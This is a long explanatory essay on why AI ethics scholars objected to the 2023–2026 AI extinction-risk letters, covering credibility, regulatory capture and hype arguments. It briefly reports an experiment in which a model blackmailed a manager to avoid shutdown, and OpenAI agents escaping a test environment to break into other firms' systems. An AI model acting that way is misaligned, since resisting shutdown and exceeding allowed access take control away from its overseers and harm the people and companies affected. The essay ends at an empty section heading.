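# Why AI ethics scholars declined to sign AI risk letters

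## The letters, and what counts as declining to sign

Since March 2023, non-profit groups, researchers and employees of AI companies have published open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories fear that such systems could escape human control or even cause human extinction. Thousands of people have signed, including some of the most cited living computer scientists. But many of the scholars best known for studying the harm AI does today did not sign the first letters, and several published their reasons within days.

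In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) covers the same range, "from loss of control to extinction". AI ethics scholars study the social harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, labour abuse and the taking of data. Journalists usually contrast them with AI safety researchers, who work on keeping future, more capable systems from causing catastrophes, though some people do both kinds of work.

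### The two letters of 2023

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 28 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The signatories also called for longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for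 harm, and public money for safety research.

Its best-known passage is a series of questions about whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and risk "loss of control of our civilization." A reader could therefore find present-day worries in the text, mixed with much more speculative ones.

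The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Over 1,100 people had signed by the first evening, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous. The Institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

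Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence "extinction statement". Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explained that they kept it brief because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text would make this easier and show how many others shared the concern. They asked for no particular policy.

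More than 350 people had signed when Goudarzi (2023) reported on the statement that day for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, headed the list, followed by Bengio and the chiefs of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The list also includes many people from outside computer science, among them the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the climate writer Bill McKibben and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

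### The letters that followed

Later organisers changed both what the letters asked for and who could sign them. In the table, "superintelligence" means a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Letter and publisher | Request | Who could sign, or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *AI Licensing for a Better Future*; Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | Three US policies against current and future harms | List now closed |
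| February 2024 | Letter on long-view leadership; The Elders and the Future of Life Institute | World leaders to act on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | 2,672 names |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter; AI company staff | Freedom for staff to raise safety concerns without retaliation | Current and former employees of AI companies |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines; three AI policy and research organisations | Governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI | Public figures, experts and organisations |
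| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence; Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | The general public; 134,015 names |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration; a coalition that the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate | 34 principles, from human control to company liability | Organisations and prominent individuals |
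| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier"; AI company employees | Pacing of the most advanced AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies |

The Institute's own index dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, but SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) gives the date as 22 October. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, and the total has more than doubled since. Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* lists thirteen signatories to the "right to warn" letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, six of them unnamed, and two came from Google DeepMind.

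### The scholars

A jointly written paper drew four of the central scholars into the affair. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (under the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell) published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They argued that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without reference to meaning. They also argued that ever larger models harm the environment, use training data too vast for anyone to inspect properly, and tempt readers to see a mind behind fluent prose.

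The pause letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to that phrase lists twelve works in alphabetical order, starting with the Stochastic Parrots paper. A reader of the footnote could think the paper's four authors believed in human-competitive machine intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of what they had argued. If they had said nothing, that impression would have gone uncorrected.

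They responded through the DAIR Institute (2023) on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including measures such as watermarking that they had proposed themselves in 2021, but wrote that these "are overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Reuters covered the dispute under the headline *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team with Mitchell until December 2020, when a conflict over the Stochastic Parrots paper ended her time there. She then founded the DAIR Institute, which studies AI independently of the large technology companies. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major was a doctoral student in the same field. Mitchell, a computer scientist, became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI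 models.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist who worked on Google's ethical AI team, is director of research at DAIR. Sasha Luccioni, who was a research scientist and climate lead at Hugging Face, measures the energy use and emissions of AI systems. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who was a Mozilla fellow in 2023, became known for her audits of commercial facial recognition. Meredith Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies.

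Arvind Narayanan teaches computer science at Princeton. He and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter about claims for AI that do not hold up. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, where he leads a laboratory on machine intelligence and moral theory. Lazar, Narayanan and Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai published an essay objecting to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI but denied that this risk was among the world's most urgent problems.

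### Refusal, objection and exclusion

Press reports often conflate three situations. In a refusal, an organiser asks someone to sign and that person says no. In an objection, someone publicly criticises a letter and does not sign it, whether or not anyone asked them to. In an exclusion, the organisers' rules prevent someone from signing. A missing name alone does not establish any of these, because the person may have been travelling or may never have heard of the letter.

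In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Some people presumably declined, but the FAQs do not name the people the Institute asked, so evidence of a refusal would have to come from the person who refused.

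That evidence is missing for the eleven scholars. The DAIR authors do not mention an invitation in their reply, and neither do Lazar and colleagues in their essay. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* includes criticism of the extinction statement from Bender, Luccioni and Raji but does not say whether the organisers had contacted them. "Declined to sign" is therefore fair shorthand for people who knew of a letter, disagreed with it and said so, but it is too strong if it suggests that each of them turned down a request.

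The clearest recorded case of someone deliberately not signing comes from outside AI ethics. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton said in May 2023 he had not signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He thought a pause was unrealistic, but he signed the extinction statement the same month. Even he did not say that anyone had asked him to sign the pause letter.

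Almost all of the eleven objected to one or both letters. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell objected to the pause letter in a joint reply, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it in their newsletter within days. Bender, Luccioni, Raji, Narayanan and Lazar objected to the extinction statement. Hanna made her case with Bender in an essay for *Scientific American* that August. Whittaker made hers in press interviews, so her reasons have to be pieced together from those remarks.

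Lazar may have signed the pause letter. Daily Nous named him as a signatory by the evening it appeared, but that early listing may be unreliable, because the letter had leaked before its planned release and, as the Future of Life Institute admitted, people had maliciously added false names. If his signature was genuine, he signed a letter with concrete demands in March and objected in May to a sentence with none. He would then be a critic of one text, which would be a good reason not to treat the scholars as opponents of AI warnings in general.

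Only the later letters could have excluded any of the eleven. "Pacing the Frontier" was a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, so Bender, who works at a university, could not have signed it. It is less clear whether the "right to warn" letter excluded Gebru, Mitchell, Hanna and Whittaker, because its organisers included former employees and all four had worked at Google. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is open to endorsement by organisations and "prominent individuals", which would include most of the eleven but might have excluded a doctoral student. Whittaker appears to have endorsed it, since the business site i-SCOOP lists her as a signatory alongside Bengio and Russell.

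A missing signature does not by itself show that someone rejected a letter's warning. The Decoder, a German site for AI news, noticed that Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were missing from the extinction statement. LeCun was an outspoken sceptic of such warnings, but Marcus had signed the pause letter two months before. Some people who work on AI ethics did sign the extinction statement, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI then at the University of Edinburgh, Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, and Thryn Shapira, the AI ethics lead for Google Photos.

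### The objections in brief

The scholars did not all give the same reasons, and few of them gave every reason. Their published criticisms come down to six:

- Academics who sign beside the chiefs of AI companies lend credibility to the people who build and profit from the systems, and who would like a hand in writing the rules.
- Warnings about all-powerful machines work as advertising, because they make today's products look far more capable than they are.
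- The predicted harms are too vague and speculative to rank with pandemics or nuclear war.
- The letters leave out the workers who label and filter training data, and the artists and writers whose work companies took without consent.
- Talk of extinction draws public attention and political effort away from harms that people are suffering now.
- The sponsors and fellow signatories are themselves a reason to stay away, above all the Future of Life Institute, which the DAIR authors tie to longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

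## The objection that signing lends credibility to AI company chiefs

Executives of the major AI companies did not sign the pause letter. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the extinction statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new statement did away with "that contentious pause business altogether". So the chiefs signed a statement that placed no demands on them after declining to sign a letter that called for a six-month halt to some of their work. This contrast gives the scholars' first objection much of its strength.

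### How a signature lends credibility

A one-sentence statement contains no argument or evidence, so its weight comes from the people who sign it. When a respected academic signs beside Altman, readers learn that the two agree about a danger. They may also conclude that the academic regards Altman as a responsible man doing his best with a risky technology. The academic may not believe this, but cannot say so with a signature alone. Altman benefits because readers trust the academic's independence and have reason to doubt his.

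That trust becomes useful once governments start writing rules. Legislators like to consult people who seem knowledgeable and candid, and a chief executive who has warned of extinction seems to be both. The Los Angeles Times, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), recalled that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation and then taken part in the discussions when legislators wrote it. Critics call the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

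The argument's last step is that the extinction statement draws attention away from companies' responsibility. The statement does not mention companies, and its comparison with pandemics makes AI look like something that happens to people, when firms build and sell it. (The comparison with nuclear war does imply human responsibility, since governments start wars.) DAIR had insisted on corporate responsibility in its reply to the pause letter, and it reissued that reply on the day the extinction statement appeared. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted DAIR's claim that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

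Luccioni told Vice that she saw the statement as a way for companies like OpenAI to "control the narrative" and draw attention away from whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the systems were legal. Bender connected it with Altman's remark a week earlier that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The draft would have made companies summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. Bender thought that European regulators were standing up to the companies, and that it was "no wonder" if they now wanted "to reframe the discussion".

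Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, gave the fullest account of the motives in an essay for Undark. He knew many of the signatories, counted some as mentors and friends, and thought most were sincere. But he saw two reasons why people who build and profit from AI might want the public to think about extinction. The first was that calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than repairing the damage their systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and growing energy use. He expected action on extinction risk to amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. The second was that a frightening warning also advertises the product. In his view, talk of an existential threat gives AI insiders more prestige and points towards the lenient rules they want.

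Calo's argument holds even if no one is lying, because a sincere signature raises a company chief's status as much as a cynical one does, and probably more.

Whittaker had already complained about whose warnings about AI people believe. In the week in May 2023 when Hinton's departure from Google became news, she called his warnings a "redemption tour" in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said Hinton had not supported Gebru, Mitchell or her when they were in conflict with Google. (Whittaker says the company forced her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave.) Staying silent at such a time, she said, was "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". She said women, particularly Black women and women of colour, had raised the earliest and most specific worries about AI, and that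 people had found them easy to ignore but took the matter seriously once they heard it "from the father".

She was talking about Hinton's interviews, before the extinction statement existed, but her complaint applies fairly well to the statement too. Its list of signatories, with Hinton at the top and the company chiefs just below, ranks people by the prestige that she thought had silenced her colleagues. She also said that the technology belonged to "a handful of corporations who will ultimately make the decisions", which a warning about AI in general leaves out.

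There is a precedent in climate politics. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, published in June 2026, recalls that Saudi Aramco, Shell and other producers declared their support for an effective global climate agreement before the Paris talks of 2015. Many backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. They also gave millions to academic institutions, which lent credibility to the idea that oil companies would lead the way out of oil. A few European producers later published fairly plausible plans to shrink their fossil fuel business, apparently because they feared governments would force them to. Governments did not, and the companies withdrew most of the plans. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the oil companies had spent years playing down the danger of their product, whereas Altman was writing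 about the danger of superhuman AI in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI.

### Replies from the signatories' side

People seldom exaggerate the dangers of what they sell. American courts admit some second-hand testimony because a person is unlikely to say something damaging about himself unless it is true. A chief executive who says that his industry's product might kill everyone appears to be making that kind of statement. A reader who commented on Calo's essay suggested that the signatories may want people to believe in the risk "because they believe it". The same reader noted that if companies held back from building AI, they would also avoid the present harms that Calo listed.

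But a statement against one's own interest is good evidence only if the speaker gives something up by making it, and the chiefs who signed in May 2023 gave up very little. No product came off the market. Altman's 2015 writing is better evidence of the chiefs' sincerity than his signature.

By 2026 AI companies had more to lose from such warnings. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Both companies were planning to sell shares to the public at the time, according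 to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, and Hubinger's estimate seems unlikely to help a share sale. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the employees' warnings as a charge against Anthropic rather than a reason to find it credible.

Many signatories of the extinction statement also had no stake in any AI company. In a comment under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was glad to see the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, on the list. Their signatures counter the claim that the companies invented the fear, but they don't answer the scholars' objection, which depends on there being independent signatories whose credibility the company chiefs can borrow.

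Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after it appeared he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not actually think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had agreed that it deserved a similar effort. He quoted with approval the essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan against the statement. The New York Times had reported the statement under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", so his name had helped to support a claim that he did not hold and that the headline credited to executives. He decided that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

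Declining to sign also has a drawback, because if independent experts leave the warnings to company chiefs, legislators will hear about the danger mainly from the people causing it. Critics can also hold a chief to his signature later, as happened to Amodei in November 2026 (described below). So a scholar deciding whether to sign has to guess whether the chief will use the shared warning more effectively than his critics will. In 2023 it was reasonable to be pessimistic about this, since the statement contained no commitment that anyone could enforce.

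### What the companies lobbied for

Later events can test the claim about regulatory capture, although critics disagree about what it predicts. Calo expected easy rules, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, expected burdensome ones. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Fortune, June 2023) reported his fear that regulation would create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors", safe from start-ups and open-source competitors. One critic can therefore call it capture when a company opposes a rule, and another when the company supports it. A fair test depends on who bears the cost of the rule and what the rule would replace.

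The earliest evidence comes from Europe. OpenAI was resisting a binding law on present uses of AI in the same month that its chief executive warned about future ones, as the critics would expect. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that this approach then worked. In September 2023, he writes, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

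The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but he gives no evidence that the extinction warning changed her policy, and the companies did not get everything they wanted. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A similar requirement had prompted Altman's threat to leave, but OpenAI stayed. Kayser-Bril also says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the statement, but the Center for AI Safety did, a small mistake that shows how easily the chiefs' names draw attention away from everyone else involved.

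Anthropic's record in 2026 is harder to classify. In June Amodei published a policy plan under which the government would "have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that it judged too risky. In September, however, the press obtained a draft bill that the company had sent to a few congressional offices. The draft would have pre-empted, or overridden, some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company accepted pre-emption only in exchange for a stronger national standard. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. He also promised to revise the language on pre-emption.

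Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that the extinction risk is real, reproduced Cimino's defence and rejected it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He judged that the draft fell short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic itself had set as the condition. He later added that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. A company that warns of catastrophe had written a bill about itself that would have removed some of the tougher rules, which is close to what the scholars had feared in 2023.

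Amodei then answered his critics in public. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the lawyer Nathan Calvin had drawn up nine complaints against the company. One was that Anthropic had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei countered with a list of positions that had cost the company something:

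- support for SB 53, a California law on the safety of the most advanced models;
- a delay to its Mythos model;
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- a clash with the US Department of War.

He conceded that someone could find an ulterior motive behind each. Mowshowitz accepted that these positions had come at substantial cost, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

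Some of Anthropic's other positions would also hurt its competitors. The company supports export controls, which limit what Chinese rivals can buy. It did not sign a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and hundreds of other companies did. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argued that the company's talk of safety hid a plan to control the technology. It pointed to Anthropic's lobbying for mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the output of another. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's reply that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The facts support either reading, since tests for dangerous capabilities would restrain Anthropic as well as its rivals, but a rich company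 can afford them more easily.

On the whole, the conflict of interest that critics described in 2023 has proved real, and AI companies now have the influence those critics expected. Altman told reporters in July 2026 that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. But the companies have not used their influence only to weaken rules. The objection is weakest in its assumption that the academics who signed in 2023 helped the companies gain that influence. Governments would probably have consulted the chiefs of companies this large anyway, and nobody has shown that a few more or fewer professors on a list made a difference.

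### Company names on the later letters

Organisers since 2023 have handled company signatures in different ways. The initial names on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page include Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. An academic who objected to sharing a list with a company founder would have had the same problem with the red-lines call as with the extinction statement, although the red-lines organisers did ask governments for prohibitions.

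The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement was much harder for a laboratory chief to sign than the 2023 sentence, since several laboratories openly hope to build what it would prohibit. A chief executive could go unnoticed on so long a list, but signing would commit him to something, which the 2023 sentence did not. Press coverage led with Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom runs an AI company. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has a principle on the matter headed "No Regulatory Capture", under which AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them". Whittaker's apparent endorsement fits what she had said about corporate power in 2023.

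### The pacing letter

By contrast, only people who worked for the AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit.

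The signatories feared that AI systems would soon automate much of AI research, and that progress might then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field. Their reasoning follows the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind the others, so each keeps going. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

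The scholars' original objection does not apply, because nobody outside the industry could lend it credibility by signing, but the worry about capture applies more strongly than before. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments in which two signatories sought to limit the oversight they were requesting. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, preferred that the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the instruments of governance would not become sprawling or excessive.

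Still, 1,134 employees are not 1,134 chief executives. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Other companies | 18 |

Nearly half of the 1,134 signatories came from Anthropic, which had itself called in June for a coordinated way to pause. But 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing could harm them. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed openly and resigned six weeks later, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The companies had reasons to keep employees like him quiet. The New York Times reported that they also feared antitrust action if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Cartels usually involve agreements of this kind, in which rivals hold back a product.

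Some who take extinction risk seriously welcomed the letter as a modest first step. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that its content ought to be uncontroversial, because governments and companies will need to prepare long before they have to act. Nolan also quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Neither her article nor the Axios report quotes an AI ethics scholar, so they don't show whether such scholars approved of the letter. One signatory, Laura Weidinger of Google, comes from a neighbouring field and is known for cataloguing the ethical and social risks of language models, so at least one specialist in present harms thought the request worth signing.

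### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026, just before Anthropic's first day on the stock market, critics of the company published what they called the "misanthropic statement". The National counted at least 80 signatories, including Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Tegmark claimed that the company's leaders warned of extinction in public while telling prospective investors that self-improving AI was their "competitive advantage".

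Bender, Luccioni and Calo had made much the same accusations against the extinction statement, but these came from people who had spent years warning about extinction. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to both Anthropic and its accusers, also lists Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety among the signatories. In 2023 Hendrycks's organisation had published the extinction statement, which Amodei signed, and Hendrycks had described it as a "coming out" for industry leaders. Three years later he signed the judgement that Amodei's company "is not a safe AI company".

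The two sides still differ about the remedy. Tegmark and his co-signatories object that Anthropic is building what it says it fears. Whittaker and Bender also doubted the fear itself, and wanted governments to deal with what the companies were already doing. None of the signatories named in The National and Dossier is among the eleven scholars. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, comes closest to their field.

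## The objection that the letters advertise AI's power

Bender and Whittaker doubted the danger, and their doubt supports an objection that would apply even if no company chief had signed a letter. Saying that a product might end humanity implies that it is immensely powerful. The critics call this hype, meaning talk that overstates what AI systems can do, whether it promises benefit or disaster. On this view, an academic who signs an extinction warning helps to sell AI, even if she dislikes the companies that make it.

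### How a warning can sell a product

On the day the extinction statement appeared, Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about media and technology, described its signatories as "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", according to Popular Science. People who shout this before a fight want onlookers to believe they would win.

Most industries keep quiet about the dangers of their products. Kayser-Bril recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to ask for more research. They had no reason to emphasize the danger, because it didn't make cigarettes more appealing. AI's danger and usefulness both come from its intelligence, so a system clever enough to overpower humanity could presumably also do useful work, such as a company's accounting.

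Presenting AI as powerful helps companies attract customers. *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (t3n, 2026), an article about Gebru's and Bender's warnings against hype, reported Anthropic's claim in April 2026 that its Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding weaknesses in software. Anyone who runs a computer network would find that alarming and would also want the model. Hype puts a vaguer pressure on managers. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast episode from autumn 2025, Hanna described hype as "premised on fear of missing out", and Bender added that bosses who feel this fear order their staff to use AI.

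Legislators may defer to people who predict doom. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, asked participants at one of his nine AI forums for their "P(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. Bender and Hanna open their book *The AI Con* with this scene because they think he asked the wrong question.

Bender stated the objection most simply in a November 2023 thread, where she called AI doomerism, the belief that AI will probably destroy us, another kind of AI hype. If software could take over the world, she wrote, "it must be something amazing". She and Hanna later told KQED that doomers and boosters (who expect AI to solve our problems) agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

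Hanna added that the two camps contain many of the same people. She cited *AI 2027*, a forecast in which everyone dies in one of the two endings, and said its lead author worked at OpenAI. That author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence in it, so he is a poor example. But she was right that many people who fear AI work for the companies building it, as the pacing letter later showed.

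Gebru made this point repeatedly in 2026. Tafani (2026), in *when you talk about these systems as conscious, you’re actually doing marketing*, reproduces remarks Gebru made to the Guardian in May. The Guardian's columnist thought that AI's mimicry had fooled the biologist Richard Dawkins. Gebru said that AI companies gain from such mistakes and themselves promote the idea of superintelligence or consciousness. She added that OpenAI had first presented itself as a non-profit that would save people from these machines.

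In October, shortly after winning a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thought they wanted to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. A month later, the journalist Gil Duran interviewed her in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) and asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources. The suggestion is plausible, because a firm that claims to be building something godlike can ask for more land, water and electricity than a firm that makes office software.

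The objection combines the claim that AI is weaker than the warnings imply with the claim that the warnings make money for AI companies. Either could be true without the other, since a company might profit from an accurate warning or lose customers over an exaggerated one.

### Digital minds

The DAIR Institute reply to the pause letter makes a stricter argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. According to the reply, the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" would mislead people even if everyone who used it meant well.

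Their reasoning starts from the claim in their 2021 paper that a language model strings words together without reference to meaning. Bender explained to KQED why the resulting text is so convincing. Fluent speakers almost never encounter a word's form (its spelling or sound) without its meaning, so when they read fluent text, they assume somebody meant something by it, when in fact they are supplying the meaning themselves.

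If experts then describe the system as a mind, they confirm the mistake. As a result, the DAIR authors expected, people would trust what a chatbot writes when they ought to check it, and would blame "the AI" when something goes wrong, although a company chose the training data, built the system and released it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Bender recommends naming the people involved, for instance by saying that people who want to build these systems are amassing lots of data, instead of saying that AI needs lots of data.

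Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, compared its signatories with the atomic scientists who had warned the world about their own work. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a podcast episode from May 2026, discusses a public event on AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. The guest, Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, objected to the nuclear comparison. She said that nobody debating nuclear weapons talks as if the bombs made the decisions, whereas the speakers at the Sanders event had attributed all the agency to the machine.

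At that event Max Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI learned that a manager was going to shut it down, found evidence in the company's email that he was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. "No one told the AI to blackmail," Tegmark said. Bender described the same events as people at Anthropic writing interactive fiction with their model Claude, which produced a sequence of tokens (pieces of words) that roughly matched Tegmark's story.

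Her version is more accurate in one respect, because the company, the emails and the affair were invented. But this weakens Tegmark's worry less than she seems to think. A model connected to a real email account could send a similar threat to a real person, whether or not it wanted anything, although an invented scenario cannot show how likely that is. The AI researcher David Krueger said at the event that the danger lay in agents, which companies deliberately build to act on their own, rather than in chatbots. Hanna asked why he focused on the machines' autonomy rather than on the people in companies and governments who connect them to critical systems. Both could be right, since an agent may behave unpredictably because a company gave it access it should not have had. Either way, the company is responsible.

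The argument from wording is a good reason to rewrite a warning but a weak reason to dismiss it. A warning can express fear of AI systems and still hold companies responsible, as a lawsuit of November 2026 shows. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four non-profits asked a California court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs fear that autonomous systems could escape human control, and they accuse the companies of breaking the state's unfair competition law.

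### The superintelligence statement

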